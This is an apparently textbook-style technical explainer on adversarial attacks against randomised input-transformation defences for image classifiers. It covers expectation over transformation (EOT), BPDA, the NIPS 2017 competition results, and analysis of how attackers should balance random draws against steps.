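The first of these two claims is about computation. An attacker who computes the gradient for all 12,528 patterns needs that many forward and backward passes per step, almost 600 times as many as for 21 patterns. That would have been very slow in 2017, but it matters only if the attacker has to include every pattern in every step.

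The claim about convergence is that an attacker might never find a perturbation that fools most patterns, however long the attack runs. If so, the defence would have removed adversarial examples, not just made them harder to find. But Xie and colleagues' only evidence was the 21-pattern attack, which had converged on nearly all its patterns. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack had overfitted to its fixed set, and they later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% by attacking the whole distribution.

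### Cropping, reconstruction and quilting

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations. Two of them, JPEG compression and storing each colour value in three bits, are deterministic. Both were weak when the attacker computed perturbations on the network that the defence used. The other three can be random.

The simplest of these defences is random cropping. The program cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges each to the original size and averages the network's predictions. Cropping and enlarging change the position and scale of the perturbation, much as resizing and padding do.

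Total variance minimisation discards about half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Let m be a mask that is 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel discarded. The program looks for the image z that minimises

‖m · (z − x)‖ + 0.03 · TV(z),

where TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. The first term keeps z close to the remaining pixels, and the second favours smooth images. Since adversarial perturbations consist mostly of small local variations, the smoothing tends to remove them.

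Image quilting replaces all of the original pixels with patches from a database. The database holds a million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, cut from unattacked photographs. For each part of the image, the program finds the K most similar patches, picks one at random and joins it to its neighbours along seams that are hard to see. The attacker's altered pixels never reach the network, so the attacker can influence only the choice of patches.

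Guo and colleagues attacked these defences with FGSM, ten-step I-FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. The attacker had the network's weights but did not know that the defence would transform the image. With a standard ResNet-50, averaging over crops gave the correct label for 40% to 60% of attacked images, and the other two random methods did so for 30% to 40%. The network correctly classified 76% of unaltered images.

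Much of the remaining loss occurred because the network had not been trained on transformed images. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on such images and tested them on the same adversarial images, computed on the standard network. Quilting now withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks. In a harder test, the attacker computed new perturbations on the retrained networks, still without the transformation. The table gives the accuracies for perturbations whose Euclidean length averaged 6% of the image's. The last row is for a network with adversarial training and no transformation.

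| Defence | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM, ten steps | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The random defences scored far better than adversarial training against I-FGSM, but the gap between 5.07% and 43.89% does not show which defence is more robust, because the attackers had different information. The attacker computed gradients of the exact function that would classify the image when attacking the adversarially trained network, but left out the transformation when attacking the other three. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured their defences, but add that adversarial training had the advantage of having seen FGSM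 images in advance.

One step of FGSM also lowered accuracy under total variance minimisation more than ten steps of I-FGSM did, to 31.37% compared with 40.99%. The two attacks' perturbations had the same average size, so size cannot explain this difference, although it might explain the one for resizing and padding. I-FGSM probably did worse because its extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the untransformed image, which the network never received.

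Guo and colleagues conclude that randomness is "particularly crucial" to a strong defence, but their experiments give this little support. In the tests on the standard network and in the one where quilting withstood 80% to 90% of attacks, they set K = 1, so the program always took the most similar patch and chose nothing at random. Quilting succeeded there because it changed the image in a way the attacker had not expected. Testing whether randomness helps would have required an attacker who knew the transformation but not the random choices.

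### The NIPS 2017 competition

Other people also attacked resizing and padding. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS machine-learning conference. Teams submitted 107 defences for image classifiers, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers ran these programs on 5,000 new images that they had kept secret, and chose a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random for each batch of 100 images.

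Xie and colleagues entered a stronger version of their defence. It used the adversarially trained network, chose sizes from 310 to 330 pixels, mirrored the image half the time and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. It labelled about 92% of the adversarial images correctly on average, a score of 0.924, and came second among the 107 defences. The same network without randomisation scored 0.773 and came 56th.

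The rules prevented attackers from adapting to any particular defence. Each attack program received the images and the budget, and had 500 seconds to produce one altered version of each image in a batch. The organisers then gave the same altered images to every defence. An attack program could not query or identify the defences, so its author had to look for perturbations that would fool unknown classifiers in general. Xie and colleagues say in their part of the report that the attackers did not know about the randomisation layers.

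Attackers could, however, download the adversarially trained network that Xie and colleagues used. The two best teams in the untargeted track, TSAIL and Sangxia Huang, both included it among the networks on which they computed their perturbations. They therefore had direct gradients for the network without randomisation, but their perturbations had to happen to work on the randomised version too. In that respect, the rise from 0.773 to 0.924 is like the result against an unaware attacker.

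The ranking also averaged each defence's results over all attacks, strong and weak. Kurakin and colleagues computed each defence's worst-case accuracy, meaning its accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. This was 25.2% for resizing and padding, and 11.8% for the winning defence, a neural network that removed noise from the image. The best worst-case accuracy in the competition was 53.6%, from a defence that came 24th.

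Huang's attack, which came second in both attack tracks, also casts doubt on the idea that randomness prevents an attacker from countering a transformation. In the untargeted track he used I-FGSM but averaged the gradient at each step over several networks and a few random distortions of the image, such as small changes of scale and angle. He did this to help the perturbation transfer to unknown classifiers, not to defeat any particular random defence. The program took about four seconds per image, and even the most resistant defence mislabelled 34% of the attacked images.

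The organisers argue that a contest is a better test than an evaluation by a defence's own inventors, because independent attackers have a reason to succeed. This is fair, but the result is strong evidence only about attackers who know nothing about the defence, and much weaker evidence about those who know that it resizes and pads the image.

### The case for the weaker attackers

Both groups had reasons for testing against attackers with limited knowledge. Xie and colleagues point out that not even the defender can know the pattern in advance, because the program chooses it only when it receives the image. They consider their 21-pattern attacker very strong already, given the computation that more patterns would require. Guo and colleagues say that most real attackers cannot see the network at all, so giving them its weights is already a harder test than most defences would face in practice.

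Guo and colleagues also argue that randomness itself makes a defence harder to attack, because the attacker must find one perturbation that changes the label across the whole distribution of transformed images, not just for one image. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since any perturbation that works on every draw also works on each one separately. But it does not establish how much harder the task is, and an attack that never attempts the task cannot measure this.

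Guo and colleagues are less consistent about secrecy. They criticise earlier defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, because an attacker who knew about them could adapt, and they list effectiveness against an informed attacker among their own aims. Yet in their experiments they hide the transformation from the attacker, and they leave attacks designed to get around it to future work. After Athalye and colleagues broke the new defences, Guo and colleagues told them privately that quilting might do better against an attacker who did not know its exact implementation.

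Later designers of random defences used similar tests. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing about a hundred pixels, mostly in the background, with random neighbours and then smoothing the image. I-FGSM reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 to 14.1%, and pixel deflection raised it to 83.7%. Prakash and colleagues called the attacks white-box because the attacker had the network's weights, although the attacker did not know about the defence.

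Prakash and colleagues also compared their method with the two earlier ones, using only results for attackers unaware of the defence. In their table, resizing and padding recovers 96.9% of C&W images. The table omits the one-pattern and 21-pattern attacks, although the defence's inventors had found that it kept only 62.9% accuracy against the 21-pattern attack.

The practice continued after Athalye and colleagues published their attacks. In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced majority voting with a small extra network that takes as input the spread of class probabilities over many random draws. They reported that it was 3.6% more accurate than voting on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. They measured success by the recovery rate, which is the share of images fooling the bare network that the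 defence labels correctly. This rate does not cover the images an attacker would find by targeting the defence itself, which may be quite different.

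## Adapting the attack to the random transformation

To counter a random transformation, an attacker has to change only the gradient in I-FGSM. The sign step and the clipping can stay as they are. The attacker has five main choices of gradient, depending on which version of the defence they differentiate.

| Degree of adaptation | Gradient at each step | Gradients per step | What the perturbation fits |
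|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network | Without the transformation | 1 | The untransformed image |
| One fixed draw | Through the same draw every time | 1 | That draw |
| A fixed set of m draws | Mean over the same m draws every time | m | Those m draws |
| One fresh draw | Through a new draw at each step | 1 | The distribution, noisily |
| n fresh draws | Mean over n new draws at each step | n | The distribution, less noisily |

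In 2017, Guo and colleagues tried only the first of these against their defences, and Xie and colleagues tried the first three. Drawing fresh patterns at each step, instead of reusing a fixed set, prevents the overfitting that protected resizing and padding. An attacker who reuses a fixed set adjusts the perturbation to the same few patterns at every step. When the patterns are fresh, each new gradient comes mostly from ones the attacker has not used before, so it corrects a perturbation that works only on the old ones.

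Drawing fresh patterns at each step also overcomes the objection that attacking every pattern would take too long. An attacker can take 600 steps, with 21 fresh patterns at each, using about as much computation as one exact gradient over all 12,528 patterns of resizing and padding.

### Averaging the gradient over draws

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method under the name expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a single change δ that makes the average loss over the random draws as large as possible. Suppose that the defence uses transformations t₁, …, t_K with probabilities p₁, …, p_K, and write L_k(x) for L(f(t_k(x)), y), the loss under the k-th transformation. The expected loss is

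J(x) = p₁L₁(x) + … + p_K L_K(x).

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the probabilities are constants, so

∇J(x) = p₁∇L₁(x) + … + p_K∇L_K(x).

The gradient of the expected loss equals the average gradient of the loss over random draws of the transformation. If the transformation varies continuously, like rotation by an arbitrary angle, the expectation is an integral instead of a sum, and the result still holds under mild smoothness conditions.

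The attacker can estimate this average by sampling. A transformation drawn from T is t_k with probability p_k, so the expected gradient through one random draw is ∇J. Averaging the gradients over n independent draws keeps the same expected value and makes the standard deviation √n times smaller. An attack that uses one fresh draw per step is therefore EOT with n = 1.

None of this requires knowing which transformation the defence will draw, but the attacker needs to sample from the same distribution as the defence. For example, if a resizing-and-padding defence picks the size uniformly and then the position, an attacker who picks uniformly from all combinations of size and position would draw size 330 about a hundredth as often as the defence does.

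The derivation also assumes that the probabilities do not depend on the image, which is not true of some defences. Image quilting, for example, picks at random among the patches most similar to the image, so changing the image changes which patches are available. The exact gradient then has a second term for the change in the probabilities, and an attacker who only averages gradients leaves that term out.

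Iterative FGSM with EOT works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Draw n new transformations from T.
3. For each one, transform the current image, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to the image before the transformation.
4. Average the n gradients.
5. Replace each entry of the average with its sign, multiply by the step size α, and add the result to the current image.
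6. Clip to the budget and to valid pixel values.
7. Return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

If xₛ is the image after s steps, the update is

xₛ₊₁ = clip(xₛ + α · sign((1/n) · [∇L(f(t₁(xₛ)), y) + … + ∇L(f(tₙ(xₛ)), y)])).

Line 3 backpropagates through the transformation as well as the network. If a draw moves the image five pixels to the right, the backward pass moves the gradient five pixels to the left. Gradient entries at the same position then refer to the same original pixel in every draw, so it makes sense to average them.

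With n draws per step, the attack computes n times as many gradients as ordinary I-FGSM with the same number of steps. The code library adversarial-attacks-pytorch includes a PGD version of the attack. By default, it limits the perturbation to 8/255 and takes ten steps of 2/255 with two draws per step, for a total of 20 gradients per image. These are defaults for a general tool and don't guarantee a strong attack on any particular defence.

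Papers differ slightly in what they average. Athalye and colleagues write the objective as the mean class probability over draws, whereas Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, average the gradient of the loss. These averages weight draws differently. In a two-class problem, let q be the probability that the network gives the true class under some draw. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to 1 − q, while the gradient of the probability is proportional to q(1 − q). A draw with q = 0.01, which already fools the network, gets a weight of 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.01 under the probability objective. An undecided draw with q = 0.5 gets 0.5 and 0.25. When the cross-entropy loss is averaged, draws that already fool the network can therefore determine much of each step.

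### The four-pixel example with both draws

In the earlier four-pixel example, the gradient was (3, −1, 3, −1) under one draw, which we can call A, and (−1, 3, −1, 3) under the other, B. An attack on A alone raised the loss under A by 8ε and lowered the loss under B by 8ε. If the two draws are equally likely, the mean gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), and a step along its sign adds ε to every pixel value. The loss under A then changes by

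3ε − ε + 3ε − ε = 4ε,

and the loss under B changes by

−ε + 3ε − ε + 3ε = 4ε.

Both losses rise, though each by only half as much as an attacker could achieve by concentrating on that draw.

Suppose the label changes once the loss rises by more than a safety margin, which is the same for both draws. With a margin of 3ε, the attack fools the classifier under both A and B. With a margin of 6ε, it fools the classifier under neither, although an attacker who knew the draw in advance could fool it under either one. No other permitted change to the input would fool it under both draws at that margin. The two gradients add up to (2, 2, 2, 2), so the two losses together can rise by at most 8ε, and they cannot both rise by more than 4ε.

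With either margin, an attack on A alone makes the classifier err under A but not under B, so a defence that answers from a single draw scores 50%. This score doesn't show whether one perturbation could work under both draws. When the margin is 3ε, EOT finds such a perturbation and lowers the score to 0%. When the margin is 6ε, none exists because the randomness has removed it.

With the larger margin, EOT is the weaker attack on a single-draw defence, because it never causes an error, while the attack on A succeeds half the time. The difference arises because EOT maximises the average loss rather than the chance of a wrong answer. This is one reason to keep the simpler attacks alongside EOT in an evaluation.

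The example also shows how the attack can fail with n = 1. The gradient from a single draw is right on average, but I-FGSM keeps only its signs, which are either (+, −, +, −) or (−, +, −, +) and average to zero. Starting from the original image, the attack moves back and forth along one line and never reaches (1, 1, 1, 1), however many steps it takes. Along that line, every gain under A is an equal loss under B. With two draws per step, half of all steps include one draw of each kind and move in the right direction.

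Momentum helps for the same reason, since it adds up gradients before taking the sign. With μ = 1 and one draw per step, the accumulated gradient has sign (1, 1, 1, 1) unless one draw has come up at least three times as often as the other.

### Perturbations that survive many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues first used EOT to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, rather than to attack defences. In their work, T described the camera's position, the lighting and similar conditions. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, Inception v3 labelled it "rifle", the randomly chosen target, 82 times and "turtle" only twice. The attack succeeded less often on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso", the target, in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

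Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues ran a larger test on two-dimensional images, which more closely resembles the setting of randomised-input defences. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, chose a random target label for each, and tested each finished adversarial image under 1,000 new random transformations, which included rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and added noise. The classifier correctly labelled 70.0% of the transformed originals and 0.9% of the transformed adversarial images. On average, it gave the target label to 96.4% of the transformed adversarial copies.

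For three-dimensional objects, the attack averaged over 40 rendered views at each step. Because rendering was slow, it reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step and added at least eight new ones. The method evidently works without a completely new set of views at each step.

The attack behind these results balanced success against a penalty for visible colour differences, averaged over the transformed views. It had no fixed budget, so the results do not show how robust a random defence is at ε = 8/255. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that wider distributions generally need larger perturbations. For instance, an image that must survive rotation by up to 30° needs less change than one that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling. The same is true of the four-pixel example. With a margin of 6ε, an attacker who knows the draw needs to move each pixel value by just over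 0.75ε, and one who must fool both draws needs twice that.

### Random resizing as part of an attack

Xie, Zhang and colleagues, who had introduced random resizing and padding as a defence, later used the same transformation to make attacks stronger. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) presents DI²-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM designed to fool networks the attacker has never seen. At each step, with probability p, usually set to 0.5, it randomly resizes and pads the current image before computing the gradient.

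At each step, the method of Xie and colleagues takes the gradient through one fresh draw from a distribution that leaves the image unchanged half the time. In the terms used here, that is EOT with n = 1 for that mixed distribution, even if the purpose is different. Xie and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their method from EOT because it computes no average.

The table gives success rates, so higher numbers are better for the attacker. In the first column, the attacker computed the images on Inception v3 alone, with a budget of 15 levels, and tested them on Inception v4. In the second column, the attacker used eight networks at once and ten steps, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and tested the images on the resizing-and-padding defence from the NIPS 2017 competition. In that test, p was 0.4.

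| Attack | Inception v4 | Resizing-and-padding defence |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.8% | 35.6% |
| I-FGSM with random resizing and padding | 35.5% | 58.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 36.6% | 45.7% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding | 63.9% | 69.8% |

On Inception v3, all four attacks succeeded 99.9% of the time, so in that test the gain in transfer did not reduce success on the original network. In the competition test, adding the transformation to MI-FGSM raised its success rate against the defence from 45.7% to 69.8%. The attack used only ten gradients through each network, one per step, and apart from using the same kind of transformation, it was not tailored to the defence.

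The network in the first column has no random transformation, so part of the improvement comes from better transfer in general. As a rough comparison, random resizing and padding raised the success of MI-FGSM only from 14.9% to 20.0% against a competition defence that removed noise with a neural network. The gain was larger against the defence that uses resizing and padding, which fits the idea that an attacker benefits from sampling the defence's own transformations. Many later attacks have kept the method because it improves transfer. An April 2020 note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) lists it with momentum among the techniques that substantially improve transfer.

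### Transformations without a usable gradient

EOT needs a gradient through every transformation it samples. Resizing, padding and cropping provide one, but rounding, JPEG compression and the reconstruction methods of Guo and colleagues do not. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels, a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and I-FGSM does not change the image.

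Athalye and colleagues proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for transformations that lack a usable derivative. The attacker runs the real transformation on the forward pass and replaces it on the backward pass with a similar function that has a usable derivative.

The simplest substitute is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. Let g be the transformation. By the chain rule, the gradient of L(f(g(x)), y) is the gradient of the network's loss at the point g(x), multiplied by the derivatives of g. Defences are designed to leave ordinary images recognisable, so g(x) is usually close to x. The attacker therefore replaces the derivatives of g with those of the identity, which leaves

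∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

The adapted attack is easy to program. The attacker transforms the image, computes the bare network's gradient at the transformed image, and applies the resulting step to the untransformed one. An oblivious attacker uses the same network but computes the gradient at the untransformed image x, which the network never receives.

g(x) can be close to x even when their derivatives differ. For rounding, the true derivative is 0 and the substitute's is 1. The substitute works because it follows the overall trend, that larger inputs give larger outputs, rather than the flat stretches between jumps.

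For example, suppose a defence rounds pixel values between 0 and 1 to the nearest multiple of 1/7. A value of 0.48 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. If the network's loss rises with the rounded value, BPDA gives a positive gradient, and each step raises the pixel value by 2/255. After three steps it reaches about 0.504, which rounds to 4/7, or about 0.57. A change of 6/255 in the pixel value has therefore changed the rounded value by about 36/255. A pixel value of 0.40 still rounds to 3/7 after any change within a budget of 8/255. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 22% are close enough to a threshold to cross it in a given direction, so the attacker can affect fewer pixels after rounding but changes each of them by much more.

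BPDA works for any part of a network that lacks a useful derivative, as long as the attacker can find a differentiable function that resembles it. Thermometer encoding, a defence without randomness, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity function can't approximate this encoding because the output has a different shape from the input. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope, on the backward pass only. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, the encoded network had 50% accuracy against its inventors' own attack and 0% against BPDA. Adding adversarial training raised the claimed accuracy to 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, which was lower than the accuracy of an adversarially trained network without the encoding.

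Using the real transformation on the forward pass mattered. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack was many times less effective on one defence and failed completely on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to make an image more typical before classifying it. With the substitute in both directions, the attack targets a different classifier, and a perturbation that fools it may not fool the real one. Even when BPDA works, it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are approximate.

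Some defences use a random transformation that has no usable gradient. Against these defences, the attacker runs the input through n random draws of the real transformation, passes each gradient back through a differentiable substitute, and averages the results. If no simple substitute is close enough, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate the transformation.

BPDA can still fail, as it often did against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist among the model's own outputs, so a perfect version of the defence would be vulnerable. The real version only approximates the nearest image, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under BPDA. The approximation may give some protection, or the attack may not have been good enough.

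### One perturbation for several scales

Arnab and colleagues tested the same ideas on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. They used Deeplab v2 on photographs from the Pascal VOC benchmark. This network processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. The usual score for this task is intersection over union, which for each class divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the total area that either covers.

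The attack was I-FGSM aimed at the least likely label, run for ten steps with a budget of eight levels. The table shows the percentage of the network's normal score that remained after the attack.

| Size at which the network reads the image | Attack made at 50% | Attack made at 75% | Attack made at 100% | Attack made at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 75% | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
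| 100% | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |

A perturbation made at half size did no harm at full size, but one made at all three sizes did almost as much damage at each size as a perturbation made specifically for it. The failure of single-size attacks to transfer is therefore very poor evidence that no perturbation works at every size. Arnab and colleagues concluded that attacks from several scales could defeat random resizing. However, the table covers only three fixed sizes, all of which the attacker had used, so it does not test new random draws.

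A revised version of the paper, which discusses the attacks that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018, reports a second experiment. Arnab and colleagues put one of four random transformations in front of the network: JPEG compression of varying quality, blurring of varying strength, random changes to the colour values, or conversion to grey with random weights for red, green and blue. When the attacker ignored the transformation, all four made the network considerably more robust, and JPEG compression and blurring helped most. The score on unaltered images changed by about two percentage points at most.

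The attacker then used EOT with ten draws per step, and the identity as the BPDA substitute for JPEG compression. At a budget of eight levels, this takes ten steps and therefore 100 gradients. The colour changes and the grey conversion no longer helped, and JPEG compression and blurring made the network only marginally more robust than it was without any transformation. The results varied little over nine repetitions. Ten draws and ten steps are not many, so the small advantage of JPEG compression and blurring could be real, or the attack could have stopped too early.

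Arnab and colleagues also tested attacks made for a different transformation from the one the network used. Perturbations made for JPEG compression or blurring did poorly against random colour changes or grey conversion. Those made for grey conversion carried over best. An attacker who averages over the wrong distribution can therefore lose much of the advantage of EOT, and a defender might hope to benefit from keeping the type of transformation secret. Arnab and colleagues describe this as security through obscurity, which goes against Kerckhoffs' principle.

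### The 2018 attacks on published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were presented as robust to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. Using EOT and BPDA, they broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* credits this work and the later study by Tramèr and colleagues with making adaptive attacks standard practice.

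A defence might appear broken only because it was copied badly. In slides for a talk on the work, Athalye and Carlini (2018) report that they first reproduced the original claims using the original, weaker attacks, and showed their results to the defences' inventors. They also published their code. The same copies of the defences scored well under the old attacks and badly under the new ones, which suggests that the change of attack caused the difference.

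Athalye and colleagues attacked resizing and padding on Inception v3, using 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. Each attack had a budget of 0.031 and targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. They ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed for convergence, but do not state how many draws they used per step in this experiment.

The scoring favoured the defence, because an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws of the transformation. Every attack still succeeded, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

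Under the ten-draw rule, a perturbation that fools the classifier on 90% of draws passes only about 35% of the time, and one that works on 99% of draws still fails about one time in ten. All 1,000 images passed, so the perturbations must have worked on nearly every pattern. More draws at test time would not have helped the defence, because voting or averaging over draws makes errors this common even more frequent.

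This answers the question that the 21-pattern attack left open. Perturbations that work across the whole distribution exist within a budget of about 8/255, and gradient steps can find them, so the attack converges. In terms of the four-pixel example, the safety margin was small. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from fresh draws, because the new attack also changed the optimiser, the number of steps and the budget.

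The five transformations of Guo and colleagues needed different combinations of the two methods.

| Transformation | Random? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | EOT |
| Fewer bits per colour value | No | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | No | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variance minimisation | Yes | EOT and BPDA |
| Image quilting | Yes | EOT and BPDA |

The strongest of these defences had kept more than 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues considered. The new attack reduced its accuracy at that size to 0%, and every image again received the attacker's chosen label. The attacks on total variance minimisation and quilting targeted transformations that were both random and non-differentiable, although Arnab and colleagues believed that they were the first to attack such transformations.

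The paper gives the root-mean-square size of these perturbations as 0.05 per pixel value in the text but 0.005 in the summary table. The smaller figure must be right, because the change was 1% of the image's Euclidean length in the measure that Guo and colleagues used. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so 1% of their root-mean-square value cannot exceed 0.01, and for a typical image it is about 0.005. On the scale from 0 to 255, that is a change of little more than one level.

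EOT also works when the randomness is inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's units and rescales the rest. Its inventors had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten random gradients at each step of an iterative attack and reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Under the stricter rule that all ten answers must be wrong, the accuracy was below 10%. The network therefore still sometimes classified a few images correctly, which did not happen with resizing and padding.

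Two of the nine defences held up. Both used adversarial training, and neither relied on randomness. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network below the roughly 47% already claimed for it at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

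## How many random draws and how many steps

An attacker who averages gradients over random draws must choose how many steps to take and how many draws to average at each step. Each draw requires one gradient, so 100 steps with one draw each require as many gradients per image as ten steps with ten draws each. Published attacks have used between one draw and many thousands per step, and researchers disagree about when averaging helps.

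### What noise does to a sign step

I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel value with a weak, noisy gradient moves as far as one with a strong, steady gradient. If the noise flips the sign, the value moves the full step in the wrong direction.

Suppose that one gradient entry varies from draw to draw as a normal random variable with a mean of 0.2 standard deviations. Averaging over n draws divides the standard deviation by √n, so the average has the right sign with probability Φ(0.2√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

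| Draws averaged | Probability of the right sign | Average gain compared with a noise-free step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 47% |
| 25 | 0.84 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the loss is linear and that every pixel value has the same kind of gradient. If each sign is right with probability p, right moves exceed wrong ones by a fraction 2p − 1 of all moves, so the loss rises by that fraction of the gain from a noise-free step. One draw per step gives 16% of that gain. Ten draws take ten times as much computation as one but give only three times the gain, so single draws are more efficient as long as the attack has enough steps to use them.

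### Two ways to spend 100 gradients

Suppose for now that the attacker can compute 100 gradients for this pixel value and that there is no clipping. With 100 steps of size α and one draw each, the value moves 16α in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of about 10α. With ten steps of size 10α and ten draws each, it moves 47α on average, with a standard deviation of 28α. The average movement is about 1.6 standard deviations in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

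The averaged attack moves farther, but the unaveraged attack can match it by using steps of 3α, which triples both the drift and the noise. So where the loss is nearly linear, the split between draws and steps matters little. A long run of small sign steps also averages the noise, because wrong moves partly cancel while right moves accumulate.

Adding the signs of separate gradients is slightly wasteful because it discards the size of each gradient. Under normal noise, the sum of 100 signs is about as reliable as the sign of the average gradient over 64 draws.

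### Where the split matters

The near-tie depends on the noise being symmetric. Suppose instead that a gradient entry is −1 on 60% of draws and +4 on the other 40%. Its mean is +1, so the pixel value should go up, but an attack with one draw per step moves it down 60% of the time. More steps move the value further in the wrong direction. An average over ten draws is positive 83% of the time and negative only 5% of the time. The earlier four-pixel example was a borderline case of the same problem, since the signs from its two draws cancelled exactly.

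Curvature in the loss is a reason to take more steps. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that averaging over draws improves the estimate of the gradient at the current image but gives no information about the gradient at nearby images. In the earlier two-pixel example, FGSM overshot even though the gradient had no noise, so extra draws would not have helped.

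When a pixel value reaches the correct edge of its budget, clipping cancels further moves in the right direction but allows moves back. The value therefore stays short of the edge on average, by a distance that grows with the step size. The next table gives the long-run average position of the pixel value from the illustration, with a budget of eight levels, so the best possible position is 8.

| Step size | One draw per step | Ten draws per step |
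|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 level | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 levels | 6.7 | 7.7 |

An attack with one draw per step needs small steps to stay near the edge, but it then takes more steps to get there. With steps of half a level, the value advances by an average of only 0.08 levels per step, so it needs about 85 steps to cover 6.7 levels. An evaluator who compares one draw with ten at a single large step size, or over only ten steps, will greatly overestimate the advantage of averaging.

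Very noisy transformations slow the attack. If the mean gradient is 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.2, a single draw gives the right sign 52% of the time, and the attack needs about 1,600 one-draw steps to reach the ratio it reached in 100 steps at 0.2.

### Tests at equal cost

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether attackers need EOT to break random defences. They compared attacks by the total number of gradients computed. In their simplest test, the defence rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they tried two attacks that each used 50 gradients, one with ten steps of five draws and the other with 50 steps of one draw. Both fooled the classifier on 100% of 1,000 ImageNet images. When the attacker aimed for one chosen label, both succeeded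 99.0% of the time.

These results show that 50 gradients, taken one per step, were enough to defeat a transformation that drastically changes the image. They are too close to the maximum to show which attack is stronger.

Gao and colleagues then reran five published attacks without averaging. The original attacks, by Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues, all had a success rate of 100%.

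| Defence | Original attack, steps × draws | One draw per step, steps | Success with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detection | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Discontinuous activation keeps only the largest values in a layer. This is not random, but it makes the gradient erratic, so the attacker smooths the gradient by averaging it over noisy copies of the image. Noise-based detection rejects images whose classification is suspiciously stable when the defender adds noise.

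Only the last row compares the attacks at equal numbers of gradients. Averaging did better there by 3.9 percentage points, although Gao and colleagues did not tune the step size of their version any further. In the other rows, the attack with one draw used fewer gradients and still came within two percentage points of the original. Against resizing and padding, it did as well with 200 gradients as the original did with 30,000.

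Using too few patterns per step can't explain why the 21-pattern attack by Xie and colleagues left the defended model so accurate, since Gao and colleagues succeeded with a single fresh pattern per step.

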